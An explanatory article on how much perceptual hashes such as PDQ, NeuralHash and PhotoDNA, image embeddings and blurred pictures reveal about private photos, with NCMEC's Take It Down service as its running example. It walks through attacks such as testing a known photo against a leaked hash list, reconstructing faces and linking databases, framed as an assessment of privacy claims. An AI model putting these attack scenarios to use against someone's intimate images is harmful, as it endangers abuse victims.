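# Do image hashes, embeddings and anonymised pictures protect the private photos behind them?

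## Hashes, embeddings and anonymised pictures, and what each is meant to hide

Many services that handle private photos keep or send a representation, meaning something computed from the photo, instead of the photo itself. It may be a perceptual hash, which is a short code designed to be similar for similar-looking images, an embedding, which is a list of numbers from a neural network, or the same picture with the faces blurred. Companies use representations to find copies of a known picture, recognise faces and search photo libraries. They often tell users that the original stays private because only the representation is sent. Whether that is true depends on how much information about the photo the representation retains and on what the person who obtains it already has.

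Protecting the original photos matters a great deal for a service like Take It Down. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit, runs it for people anywhere in the world who fear that a nude or sexually explicit picture of them from before they turned 18 is online or soon will be. People made more than 130,000 submissions to the service in 2025, covering more than 273,000 images and videos, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

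Suppose a teenager has sent such a photo to someone who now threatens to post it. The teenager opens the site and selects the photo. Code in the web page computes a hash on the phone and sends it to NCMEC, which adds it to a list. Participating platforms compare that list with the pictures on their public or unencrypted services and can remove any matches. Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, identified the hash as PDQ, a perceptual hash that Facebook published in 2019. They found PDQ program files in the web page, and their own copy of PDQ reproduced the part of the hash that the site displays.

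A June 2026 handout from NCMEC (2026) assures users that the image never leaves the device and that nobody views it. The inspection by Hawkes and colleagues supports this. However, NCMEC's *Privacy Policy* discloses that the organisation has access to the image's file name as well as its hash, and advises users to keep names and birth dates out of the file name.

NCMEC also promises users, on the service's question-and-answer page (July 2026 wording), that images and videos "cannot be reverse engineered or created from the hash values". Hawkes and colleagues wrote to NCMEC twice between August and December 2023 to report that their experiments contradicted this sentence. They had received no reply when they published, and the sentence is still there, unchanged.

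### Cryptographic and perceptual hashes

The promise sounds natural because many people know hashes from cryptography, where something like it is true. A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a code of fixed length. Zauner's 2010 thesis on perceptual hashing gives the usual requirements. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given code, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same code. Changing one bit of the input also changes the output so much that two photos differing in a single pixel get codes with no visible relation to each other.

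A cryptographic hash is a poor tool for finding copies of a photo, because apps and websites routinely compress or shrink photos on upload, and the hash then no longer matches. A perceptual hash must give nearly the same code for every version of a picture that a person would call the same. Its code must therefore depend on what the picture looks like, so we can't assume that it hides the picture as well as a cryptographic hash does.

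### Computing a perceptual hash

The best-known method, pHash, rests on the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which is also the basis of JPEG compression. The DCT rewrites a row of brightness values as a sum of cosine waves, from very slow ones to very fast ones. For a row of N pixels x[0], x[1], … x[N−1], the strength of wave number n is

X[n] = √(2/N) · Σ x[m] · cos((2m + 1)nπ / 2N), summed over all pixels m.

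For a row of four pixels with brightness 200, 180, 60 and 40, the formula gives 339, 137, 0 and −35. The first number measures only overall brightness. Adding 10 to every pixel raises it to 368 and leaves the other three unchanged. The second is large and positive because the row goes from light on the left to dark on the right. The last two reflect finer variation.

The code leaves out the first number. Each of the others becomes 1 if it is above their median (here 0) and 0 otherwise, so the code for this row is 100. If compression changes the pixels slightly, to 198, 183, 58 and 41, the three numbers become 136, −1 and −39 and their median becomes −1, but the code is still 100. A cryptographic hash of the pixels would change completely.

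The full method does this for a whole picture:

1. Turn the photo into greyscale.
2. Shrink it to 32 by 32 pixels.
3. Apply the DCT along the rows and then along the columns, which gives a 32 by 32 grid of wave strengths.
4. Keep only the 8 by 8 corner that holds the slowest waves, 64 numbers in all.
5. Compare each number with the median and write a 1 or a 0, which gives 64 bits.

The slow waves are worth keeping because, as Zauner explains, they hold most of an image's signal and barely change when someone edits or compresses the image. This leaves only the coarse arrangement of light and dark. Step 1 removes colour, and steps 2 and 4 remove fine detail such as skin texture or small print.

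Programs called pHash differ a little. One Go implementation, according to its documentation on pkg.go.dev, takes the median of 63 numbers and leaves out overall brightness, as in the example above. DataEval, a library for checking image datasets, uses a smaller grid when the input is very small. Two such programs can give slightly different codes for the same photo, so codes need to come from the same program to be compared.

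PDQ uses the same method on a larger grid. According to Twenning, Baier and Göbel (2023) in *Using Perceptual Hashing for Targeted Content Scanning*, it shrinks the greyscale picture to 64 by 64 pixels, applies the DCT, keeps a 16 by 16 corner and compares its values with the median to produce 256 bits.

Apple designed NeuralHash to detect known abuse images among iCloud uploads, then abandoned it after protests from privacy groups. A neural network turns the picture, in colour at 360 by 360 pixels, into a list of numbers, which a further step compresses to 96 bits. Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA in 2009 and never officially published the method. Its hash is 144 numbers between 0 and 255, at eight bits each.

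| Hash | Developer | What the code is computed from | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| pHash | open source | slowest 8 by 8 DCT waves | 64 |
| NeuralHash | Apple | output of a neural network | 96 |
| PDQ | Facebook | slowest 16 by 16 DCT waves | 256 |
| PhotoDNA | Microsoft and Dartmouth College | apparently edges in the picture | 1,152 |

### Matching by Hamming distance

A platform compares two binary hashes by counting the positions at which they differ, a count called the Hamming distance. The codes 00101 and 10101 differ in one place, so their distance is 1. Two copies of one picture should have a distance near zero. Two unrelated pictures should differ in about half their bits, because each bit is roughly as likely to differ as to match.

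McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, checked this by comparing each of a million Flickr photos with 50 others chosen at random. For most of the hashes, the distances centred on half the bits differing, and PDQ's clustered especially tightly around that point.

A platform then has to choose how many bits two hashes can differ by for it to treat the pictures as the same. A second package on pkg.go.dev repeats the threshold recommended in PDQ's own documentation, which is 31 bits or fewer out of 256. If the bits were independent coin tosses, two unrelated photos would differ in 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 8, so a distance of 31 would be about twelve standard deviations below the average. Real bits are not fully independent, so chance matches will be more frequent than this calculation implies, but the margin is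 large.

Some of NCMEC's wording is therefore imprecise. On its *Take It Down* home page, NCMEC says the hash identifies "an exact copy", but PDQ with this threshold also matches resized, recompressed and lightly edited copies. Its question-and-answer page describes each hash as unique, which no perceptual hash can guarantee, although the better ones come close. In McKeown and Buchanan's million photos, no more than five shared any one PDQ hash, and some of those may well have been re-saved copies of a single picture. With ColourHash, a 44-bit code based on colours, there were three groups of more than 20,000 photos in which every photo had the same code.

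### Embeddings, face templates, feature maps and altered pictures

NeuralHash computes an embedding, then compresses that embedding to 96 bits. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically several hundred, that a neural network computes from an image. The network is trained to give similar images nearby lists. The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and around 0 when they are unrelated.

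Embeddings can match images that differ too much for a hash to match. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) used both to remove duplicates from a large collection of images for training image generators. Removing repeated web addresses and near-identical pHash codes eliminated about 21.6 million images. But pHash missed mirrored or cropped copies, whose codes could differ as much as those of unrelated photos. A 512-number embedding from a network trained to detect copies still placed these pairs close together, which made it possible to find another 5.22 million duplicates.

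They also supply embeddings from CLIP, a network that places pictures and written descriptions in the same space. This lets a photo library find pictures matching "dog on a beach" even if nobody has labelled them.

A face template is an embedding of a face that a recognition system stores to recognise the person later. A phone with face unlock compares a new embedding with a stored template. The network that produces these embeddings has a narrower task than CLIP. It should give nearly the same numbers for one person in different light and at different ages, and clearly different numbers for anyone else.

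A feature map keeps more of the picture's layout. It is a grid of lists of numbers, one list for each region of the image, so the numbers for the top left corner stay separate from those for the middle. A camera with a weak processor can run the first layers of an object detector and send the resulting feature map to a server, which runs the remaining layers. The operator may then tell customers that no images leave the camera, which is true in the same sense as for Take It Down.

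Altered pictures are the most familiar kind. Online street maps show blurred faces and number plates, and hospitals or researchers may replace a face with an artificial one before they share a photo. The result is still a photo, and everything outside the altered area, including clothes, surroundings and other people, usually stays the same.

### What an attacker may want

If the teenager's hash reaches someone who should not have it, most people would ask whether that person can get the photo back. NCMEC answers that question, but getting the photo back is only one of five things the person might want.

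Someone with a hash may already have a photo and want to know whether the hash came from it. They can run a candidate test by hashing the photo and comparing the two hashes. Hawkes and colleagues list extracting information and inverting the hash among the attacks on perceptual hashes, but not this test, presumably because perceptual hashes are meant to find copies. Anyone judging a privacy claim still has to count it as an attack.

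An attacker may want to know who is in the photo. Re-identification means linking a representation to a particular person, or to another record of that person. Face templates are the obvious target, because a template from one database may match a template or a portrait in another. A file name such as "anna_june.jpg" stored with a hash could also identify the person, without any analysis of the hash itself.

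An attacker may settle for learning some property of the photo, such as its subject, or the sex or hair colour of the person in it. This is called attribute inference, and it can succeed even when the photo can't be reconstructed.

An attacker may want the original picture or something close to it. Reconstruction, which many papers call inversion, produces an image of the original from its representation.

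Finally, an attacker may want to know whether a given photo was in a collection or in a model's training data. Trying to find this out is called membership inference. An attacker who has a list of hashes can run the candidate test against every entry. With a trained model, the attacker has no list to check and must judge from how the model behaves. Membership in Take It Down's list is itself sensitive, because it means that somebody reported the photo as explicit and as showing a person under 18.

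### What an attacker may hold

How much an attacker can learn about a private photo depends on what they start with. The obvious starting point is the hash, embedding or anonymised picture itself, which more parties may hold than users expect. NCMEC's privacy policy allows it to share hashes with participating platforms, its service providers and, under subpoenas, warrants or court orders, law enforcement. NCMEC also warns in the policy that it cannot guarantee the security of its databases.

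An attacker may also have black-box access, meaning the ability to run the hash or network on pictures of their choice without seeing how it works inside. Anyone can run PDQ, which Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) announced as open-source software. Researchers have also gained access to closed systems. McKeown and Buchanan worked with a NeuralHash model extracted from iPhone firmware, and Hawkes and colleagues obtained PhotoDNA's code from publicly available installers of forensic software. It is therefore safer to assume that an attacker can compute whatever the service computes, except with some face recognition systems whose network runs only on the company's own servers.

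The third thing someone may have is candidate photos. The blackmailer in the example has the photo itself, which is the best possible candidate. A person with no connection to the teenager has no candidates unless the picture is already circulating.

The last is a prior, meaning what the attacker knows about likely photos before seeing the representation. It can be a trained image generator, like the one Hawkes and colleagues built from 1,000 celebrity portraits. Theirs returned rough likenesses of faces from PDQ hashes, which is why they call NCMEC's sentence "fundamentally wrong". A prior can also come from the rules of a service. Everything on the Take It Down list should come from a nude or sexually explicit picture of a minor, so whoever holds the list knows that much about each photo without reading its hash.

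How useful an attacker's possessions are depends on the aim, and a representation can prevent one aim but not another. If Take It Down used SHA-256 in place of PDQ, a stranger with the list could not reconstruct the pictures or infer anything about their content, because the codes have no usable relation to what the pictures look like. NCMEC's statement about reverse engineering would then be true for practical purposes. But a blackmailer who had both the original file and the list could compute the file's code, find it on the list and learn that the victim had reported the photo. With PDQ, the blackmailer would not need the original file, because a resized or recompressed copy would usually be enough.

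## Estimating how much a representation can reveal

A PDQ hash is tiny compared with the photo it comes from, and people who call such hashes safe usually rely on that. Their argument has four steps:

1. The function discards most of the information in the photo.
2. Many different photos therefore have the same hash.
3. Nobody can tell from the hash which of them was the original.
4. The photo therefore stays private.

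Steps 1 to 3 are correct for PDQ. A colour photo of 256 by 256 pixels has three eight-bit values per pixel, or 256 × 256 × 3 × 8 = 1,572,864 bits in total, which is 6,144 times the 256 bits of a PDQ hash. There are 2^1,572,864 possible pictures of this size and only 2^256 possible hashes, so each hash matches 2^1,572,608 pictures on average, and nobody can generally recover the exact pixels.

A representation can reveal private details of a photo even when many pictures share that representation. Nearly all of those pictures look like random noise, so an attacker can ignore them. If most of the ones that could be real photos show a dark-haired person in front of a window, the original probably does too, and the attacker learns this without knowing which picture is the original.

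Identifying someone can also take very little information. Each yes-or-no answer that splits a group in half gives one bit, and 2^33 is about 8.6 billion, so 33 such answers are enough to single out one person among 8 billion. A PDQ hash has almost eight times as many bits, so it isn't too short to identify someone. But most of those bits depend on things like lighting, pose and background, so the hash's length doesn't show that it identifies anyone.

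Recent image compressors show roughly how much a short code can convey. In *One-D-Piece*, Miwa, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) trained one neural network to turn a 256 by 256 photo into a series of 12-bit codes and another to turn the codes back into a picture. Eight codes, or 96 bits, were enough for a recognisable picture, and NeuralHash is also 96 bits long. A hash of the same length will usually reveal less, though its length alone doesn't prove that. Miwa and colleagues trained the compressor to keep what the second network needs, whereas NeuralHash wasn't designed for rebuilding pictures.

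For feature maps, even step 1 is doubtful, because a map from the early layers of a network can contain more numbers than the photo. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, added random noise to feature maps from an image classifier until their correlation with the original maps fell to about 0.3. They could still use the noisy maps from the lower and middle layers to recover pictures whose correlation with the true photos was above 0.9.

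### Nominal and effective bits

A code's length, or nominal size, sets an upper limit on how much it can reveal, but the real amount may be smaller because some bits are predictable. A bit that is 1 for nine photos out of ten conveys only about 0.47 bits of information on average, and two bits that always agree convey no more than one.

One way to measure the effective size is to count how often different photos get the same code, then calculate the length of an ideal code that would produce as many matches. In an ideal code, the bits are independent and each is 1 for half of all photos.

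In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) computed the NeuralHash codes of 202,599 celebrity portraits from the public CelebA collection and looked for clearly different photos with identical codes. With an ideal 96-bit code, the first such match would be expected after about 2^48 photos, or 281 trillion. They found it after 2^16.1, or roughly 70,000.

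The number of matches depends on the number of pairs, not the number of photos. Among 70,000 photos there are about 70,000² / 2 ≈ 2.5 billion pairs, or a little over 2^31, so one match among them suggests an effective size of about 31 bits.

A single match is weak evidence, but the estimate from the whole collection is nearly the same. The collection contains 202,599 × 202,598 / 2 ≈ 20.5 billion pairs, and 12 of them matched, which is one in 1.7 billion, or one in 2^30.7. On these portraits, NeuralHash therefore produces matches about as often as an ideal 30.7-bit code. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report the same figure.

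They also examined the individual bits in a sample of 30,000 portraits. Thirty of the 96 bits were lopsided, meaning they were 1 in fewer than 35% or more than 65% of the portraits. This alone would have brought the first match forward only to about 2^43.5 photos, so most of the shortfall must come from bits that vary together.

The effective size depends on the pictures. For photos without people, none of the bits was lopsided in this sense, and 202,599 such photos produced no match. Their effective size is therefore above roughly 33 bits, but the collection is too small to show how far above. The CelebA portraits are unusually alike because most show a celebrity facing the camera. More varied pictures of people would probably have an effective size above 30.7 bits.

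An effective size of 30.7 bits out of 96 isn't evidence of privacy, because 30.7 bits would already be enough to tell apart most portraits in a collection of many millions. The figure measures how often the codes of two portraits coincide, and the most common kinds of portrait influence it most. The average information in a code is never smaller than this figure. If the estimate is right, a NeuralHash value therefore reveals between 30.7 and 96 bits about a portrait on average.

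Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel give similar figures for PhotoDNA, 34.2 or 29.2 bits out of 1,152, depending on how different two hashes can be and still match. These figures describe the matching rule rather than the hash. A looser rule lowers them, but anyone who holds the hash still has all 1,152 bits.

### Reconstruction from a prior and a representation

The attacker's prior can be written as p(x), the probability of each possible photo x. Once the attacker has a representation r, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each photo:

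p(x | r) = p(r | x) · p(x) / p(r)

For a hash without randomness, p(r | x) is 1 if photo x has the hash r and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker in effect rules out every photo with a different hash and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Nobody can list all possible photos, so researchers train a neural network on many pairs of photos and hashes to approximate the result.

What the network returns depends on how they train it. A common choice is to minimise the squared error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the pixels of the output and those of the original. The best possible output is then the conditional mean:

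x̂(r) = E[x | r] = Σ x · p(x | r), summed over all photos x

This is the average of all photos with that representation, weighted by how likely each one is. It is the best output because the expected squared error of any guess a splits into two parts:

E[‖x − a‖² | r] = E[‖x − x̂(r)‖² | r] + ‖x̂(r) − a‖²

The first part is the same for every guess, and the second is zero only if the guess is the average.

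Suppose a pixel in a person's hair has brightness 40 in half of the photos with a certain hash and 200 in the other half. A guess of 120 is always wrong by 80, so its squared error is 6,400. A guess of 40 is right half the time and wrong by 160 otherwise, so its squared error averages 12,800. The network therefore learns to output 120, although the pixel has that brightness in none of the photos.

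When this happens all over the picture, the result is a blur. Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, trained such a network on hashes of portraits and found that its outputs drifted towards the layout that all the portraits shared.

A generative model draws one photo from p(x | r) instead of returning an average, so in the example it would return 40 or 200, each half the time. The picture is sharp and looks real, but the model fills in any detail the hash leaves open with made-up content. In *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that this is true of their own method for turning feature maps back into images.

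Sampling also reduces accuracy. In the example, each sample has an expected squared error of 12,800, twice that of the average. The factor of two holds for any model that samples exactly from p(x | r). A sharp reconstruction can therefore have a larger pixel error than a blurred one.

A person who sees only one sharp reconstruction can't tell which details are real. In *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models*, Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) suggest generating several reconstructions and checking what they share. They added noise to photos, had a generative model restore each one five times, and could estimate the accuracy of the restorations well from how similar the five versions were. In one portrait, hair colour stayed the same across versions up to a certain noise level, and the person's apparent sex did so up to a level four times as high.

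This check has a weakness, because the samples also share whatever the model's prior contains. If the model was trained only on pictures of smiling celebrities, all five versions will show a smile whatever the original looked like. To credit a detail to the representation, a researcher also has to look at samples that the model produces without the representation.

How well the prior fits the pictures also matters. Schwethelm and colleagues used a model trained on general photos to restore portraits and chest X-rays, and the less the pictures resembled its training data, the worse it did.

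### The smallest possible error

*From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (Bourne and Allison, 2026) uses the number of leaked bits to derive a minimum average error for any reconstruction attack. The paper studies neural networks trained on private photos, but the formula needs only an upper limit on the leaked bits, so it can also be used for a hash.

In the simplest case, a photo consists of m independent numbers that all follow the same bell curve. The attacker's typical error, divided by the error of the best guess without the hash, then can't fall below

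2^(−R/m)

where R is the number of bits revealed. A ratio of 1 means that the hash was no help at all.

For a PDQ hash, R is at most 256. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values. If they were independent, the ratio would be at least 0.986, so the hash could reduce the error by at most 1.4%. If 256 numbers were enough to describe the picture, the ratio could fall to 0.5, and if 64 were enough, it could fall to 0.0625.

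Real photos are far from independent numbers, since neighbouring pixels are usually similar and portraits have a lot in common with each other. The same 256 bits could therefore reveal little about someone's varied holiday photos but a lot about a collection of passport pictures. The experiments by Madden and colleagues are consistent with this. Their networks had some success on portraits and handwritten digits with the longest hash, but learned nothing meaningful from the hashes of varied photos of animals and vehicles.

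The limit applies to the average over all photos, so an attack can do better on a particular one. A low bit count also doesn't prove that nobody can learn anything. *Asymmetric Invertible Threat* (2026), which proposes a way to protect face images, includes a similar calculation, with the warning that it doesn't establish "formal inversion resistance, or provable security".

### Measures of similarity

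To say how much an attack recovered, researchers compare the reconstruction with the original. They often use SSIM, the structural similarity index, which compares the two pictures window by window. For windows with average brightness a and b, it is

SSIM = (2ab + c₁)(2s + c₂) / ((a² + b² + c₁)(v + w + c₂))

where v and w are the variances of the brightness in the two windows, s is their covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The result is 1 for identical windows and close to 0 for windows with unrelated patterns.

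| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM | brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows | A stranger in the same pose can score well, and the right person a few pixels to the side can score badly. |
| LPIPS | feature maps of both pictures from a vision network; 0 means identical | Realistic skin and hair improve the score whoever the person is. |
| Hash similarity | the share of equal bits in the two hashes | It ignores everything the hash ignores, which for PDQ includes colour and fine detail. |
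| Identity match | face embeddings of both pictures | It ignores clothes, surroundings and any text in the picture. |

A face recognition system only measures how similar two embeddings are, so deciding whether they belong to the same person requires a threshold. The false-match rate shows how strict that threshold is. At a rate of 0.001, the system wrongly accepts one in every 1,000 comparisons between different people. A loose enough threshold would count every reconstruction as a match, so a claim like "80% of the faces matched" can't be interpreted without this rate.

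These measures can also rank results in opposite orders. When Miwa and colleagues compared their compressor and similar ones with JPEG, a JPEG file of about 2,063 bytes was closer to the original pixel by pixel than the output of a neural compressor that used 48 bytes. But the neural compressor scored 2.2 and JPEG 113 on a measure of how realistic the pictures look, where lower is better.

None of the common measures closely matches human judgement. *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images* (2023) compared them with people's judgements of how much reconstructed pictures from 14 models revealed. The rank correlation was 0.29 for SSIM and 0.40 for LPIPS. At those correlations, SSIM would match people on which of two models leaks more about 65% of the time, and LPIPS about 70%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

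Measures of reconstruction quality disagree most when the reconstructions are poor. *SoK* (2025), which compares attacks that recover training data, reports a correlation of 0.43 between results based on SSIM and results based on pixel error, rising to 0.99 when low-quality reconstructions are excluded. Reconstructions from short hashes tend to be poor, so a single score is especially uninformative for them.

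### Baselines

Even a good measure means little without a baseline, which is the score an attacker would get without the representation. Only the part of the attacker's score above that baseline is a leak.

Hawkes and colleagues, for example, compared the PDQ hashes of their reconstructions with those of the original photos. For pictures rebuilt from PDQ hashes, an average of 54.8% of the bits matched, or about 140 of 256. Hawkes and colleagues argue that even a 50% match would mean they had recovered half of the image's features, but unrelated photos already match on about half their bits. Two portraits may well match on more than half, because they resemble each other, so an arbitrary celebrity portrait might have scored as well as the reconstructions. Hawkes and colleagues don't report what such a portrait would have scored.

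The same goes for the SSIM of 0.57 that Madden and colleagues obtained for portraits rebuilt from PhotoDNA hashes. They found that nobody could match the rebuilt faces with the true ones, but they did not report an SSIM for the average face, so it is unclear how much of the 0.57 came from the hashes.

Schwethelm and colleagues did include a baseline, the average similarity between unrelated test photos. With a lot of noise, their reconstructions' scores fell to this level, and they concluded that the model was then just generating random pictures. This is a sensible baseline for a model that returns samples.

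A randomly chosen photo is too weak a baseline for a network that returns averages, because its squared error is, on average, twice that of the average photo. The hash would therefore appear to leak information even if the network ignored it and always returned the same average face. Bourne and Allison instead compare with the best guess available without the leak, which for squared error is the average photo.

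For other measures, the best guess may be unknown, but researchers can still run the whole attack on meaningless input. *BrainBits* (Mayo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) did this with methods that reconstruct what a person is looking at from a brain scan. It replaced the scans with random numbers, and the pictures still scored well because the image generators had such strong priors. In another test, it compressed each scan from about 14,000 values to 50, and one method kept 75% to 100% of its original performance, depending on the measure.

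Mayo and colleagues recommend that researchers report this random baseline, the best score the generator could reach with perfect input, and how the score changes with the amount of information it receives. The same measurements would be useful for hashes and embeddings, where a researcher can also run the attack on the hash or embedding of a different photo.

The baseline needs the same number of attempts as the attack. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) examined a method that generates five pictures and keeps the one closest to the original. The method still produced plausible reconstructions from shuffled brain data. A real attacker couldn't choose a picture this way without the original.

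The baseline for faces can be high. Suppose someone claims to rebuild faces from hashes. They make nine attempts per hash and count a success if a face recognition system, set to a false-match rate of 0.001, matches any of the nine to the right person. In a test with 5,749 people, one ordinary stranger's face should match about six of them by accident. Nine such faces should match about 52, or 0.9%, so a success rate of 40% would look like strong evidence of a leak.

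In *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*, Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021) reached that rate without any hashes. They searched the output of a face generator for artificial faces that a recognition system accepts as many different people. Fewer than ten faces matched over 40% of the people in a standard test collection, with each of three leading recognition systems. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) describes a similar test with 5,749 people and a false-match rate of 0.001. Nine generated faces matched 43.82% of the people, or about 2,500, and a newer search method raised this to 58.5%.

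The false-match rate was correct for ordinary faces, but the search picked out unusual ones that the system matches to many people. On average, each of the nine faces must have matched at least 4.9% of the people, almost 50 times the stated rate.

These faces were tailored to a particular recognition system, and *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (2022) reports that they have only limited success against newer systems. The baseline therefore has to be measured on the same system and the same group of people as the attack. If the attack on the hashes matched 50% of the people and nine fixed faces matched 44%, only the difference of 6 percentage points would be evidence that the hashes had leaked anything.

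## Testing whether a known photo can be matched

Anyone who has a candidate photo can test whether it matches a hash by running the public hash program on it, without the trained model and good prior needed to reconstruct a photo from its hash. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, computed most PDQ hashes in about 0.08 seconds per photo on a laptop. At that rate, hashing 10,000 photos would take about 13 minutes.

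Developers can't remove this weakness without defeating the hash's purpose. Facebook released PDQ so that companies could tell whether two files are the same or similar without having the original image, and a blackmailer can make the same comparison.

In tests on real photos, the hash of an altered copy usually stayed close to the hash of the original. Dalins and colleagues converted 225,887 images from Australian police investigations to randomly chosen file formats. The PDQ hash stayed the same for 94.85% of them and changed by at most 30 bits for 99.96%. In tests on 250,000 Flickr photos by McKeown and Buchanan, heavy JPEG compression changed 2.4 of the hash's 256 bits on average, and reduction to a 96-pixel thumbnail changed 18. Hashes of unrelated photos differed by 128 bits on average, so even a small preview left on an old computer would usually be enough to match the photo.

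A stored hash can also become more useful to an attacker over time, as methods for comparing hashes improve. Mirroring a row of pixels changes the sign of every second wave strength in the DCT. The row in the earlier example gave 339, 137, 0 and −35, and its mirror image gives 339, −137, 0 and 35, so the code changes from 100 to 001. The Hamming distance between the two codes is large, although the change is predictable. McKeown (2025), in *Beyond Hamming Distance*, took the position of each bit into account when comparing hashes, and could then recognise mirrored copies from existing pHash and PDQ codes without recomputing them.

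### Salts and secret keys

Websites make stolen password lists harder to use by adding a salt, a random value, to each password before hashing it. For a salt to stop an attacker from testing whether a known photo matches a hash, it would have to be secret. If it were stored with the hash, the attacker could add the same salt to their own photo.

A secret salt would stop the blackmailer from computing matching codes, but it would also stop everyone else. If NCMEC and a platform each used their own secret, the same photo would have two unrelated codes and the platform would find no match. If they shared one secret, every participating company would have it. The public would have it too, because Take It Down computes hashes on the user's phone and would have to include the secret in its web page.

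Perceptual hashes need a further precaution, because the secret must not destroy the similarity between codes. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, describe one way to do this. A neural network turns the photo into an embedding e of 384 numbers, and a secret key determines 256 random lists w₁ … w₂₅₆ of the same length. Each bit of the code is

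bit j = 1 if wⱼ · e > 0, and 0 otherwise.

Two embeddings separated by an angle θ differ in any given bit with probability θ/π. A cosine similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, so around 26 of the 256 bits differ. Unrelated embeddings are at 90 degrees and differ in about 128 bits. But if two organisations use different keys, even the hashes of identical photos differ in about 128 bits, so their lists can't be compared.

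If only NCMEC held such a key, outsiders could do little with a leaked list. But users or platforms would have to send NCMEC the photo or its embedding, and NCMEC could still test any photo. Anyone allowed to submit photos and see whether they match could also test candidate photos through the service without the key, unless the service limited lookups, which some cryptographic protocols can help with. The key would also have to stay secret from people who see many photos with their codes, because each pair narrows down what the key can be.

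### False matches in a long list

Suppose a former partner has 10,000 photos from the relationship and obtains a leaked list of 300,000 hashes, slightly more than the number of images and videos that people reported to Take It Down in 2025. Comparing every photo with every hash takes n × M = 3 billion comparisons. If each unrelated pair matches with probability p, then

expected false matches = n × M × p

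and the chance of at least one is roughly 1 − e^(−nMp).

For exact matches between ideal 256-bit codes, p is 2^−256 and the expected number of false matches is about 3 × 10^−68. For an ideal 96-bit code, it is 4 × 10^−20, still effectively zero. But NeuralHash on portraits behaves like a code of only 30.7 bits. If all the photos were similar portraits, the partner should expect 1.7 false matches, with about an 82% chance of at least one.

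A distance threshold increases p, because many more codes count as a match. The table shows the effect for PDQ, assuming that its bits are independent coin tosses.

| Largest distance that counts as a match | Chance for one unrelated pair | Expected false matches in 3 billion comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.6 × 10^−78 | 2.6 × 10^−68 |
| 31 (recommended) | 8.3 × 10^−38 | 2.5 × 10^−28 |
| 64 | 2.4 × 10^−16 | 0.0000007 |
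| 83 | 9.6 × 10^−9 | 29 |
| 90 | 1.2 × 10^−6 | 3,500 |

At the recommended threshold, two photos will almost never match by chance. Beyond about 80 bits, a small change in the threshold greatly changes the chance of a match. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) used a threshold equivalent to 83 bits and reports a false-positive rate of 1%. The table gives a rate of only about one pair in 100 million at that threshold, so the paper's figure probably counts photos that match anything on a long list. For a list of a million hashes, the table would predict almost exactly 1%.

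The coin-toss model fits most pairs of real photos well. McKeown and Buchanan measured a standard deviation of 8.2 bits, close to the 8 the model predicts. But the model fails for the closest pairs, which matter most here. For 50 million random comparisons, it predicts a smallest distance of about 84 bits, but the smallest they found was 10. The two pictures may have been copies of one photo, or taken moments apart. At that rate, the partner would find about 60 such pairs in 3 billion comparisons, though an estimate based on a single pair is very rough.

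Some false matches come from the pictures' composition. Aubin and colleagues found groups of unrelated pictures whose 64-bit pHash codes differed by only one bit. One group contained a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, each small against a plain background. PDQ gives every picture a quality score from 0 to 100 that reflects how much detail it has. The documentation quoted in pkg.go.dev's *pdq* (2026) recommends discarding hashes with a score of 49 or less.

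Even a long hash can produce false matches between portraits. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel compared the PhotoDNA hashes of the CelebA portraits using Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. One pair of clearly different photos matched at a threshold of 150, and 32 pairs matched at 175. The partner's 3 billion comparisons would produce about 0.15 false matches at 150 and 4.9 at 175. The stricter threshold missed 24.1% of the near-identical pictures, compared with 17.8% at 175.

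A vendor's false-match rate is therefore of little use until it is multiplied by the number of comparisons. Kazempourradi and colleagues estimate that a service with millions of stored pictures needs a rate of at most one in 10 million comparisons. At that rate, the partner would still get 300 false matches.

But the partner can reduce false matches without a better hash. If only 20 of the 10,000 photos are the kind anyone would report to Take It Down, testing just those takes 6 million comparisons. Even with NeuralHash and portraits, the expected number of false matches falls from 1.7 to 0.003. Several matches are also more convincing than one, so a partner who holds several of the reported photos can be more confident that the matches are real. Apple's engineers similarly planned to wait for about 30 matching pictures before flagging an account.

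### Joining two databases

Equal hashes can link two records even if nobody has the photo any more. Suppose someone uses the same portrait on a dating site, under their real name, and in a patients' forum, under a nickname. Both sites store a PDQ hash and delete the picture. Anyone who obtains both databases can look for equal or nearly equal hashes and learn that the named person and the anonymous patient are probably the same.

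This kind of linkage is possible without understanding the hash. It works with SHA-256 if both sites received the identical file, and with a keyed hash if both sites use the same key. Giving each site its own key would prevent it.

Hawkes and colleagues cite a study by Qin and colleagues in which people who share intimate pictures feared that someone could link the pictures' digital fingerprints back to them.

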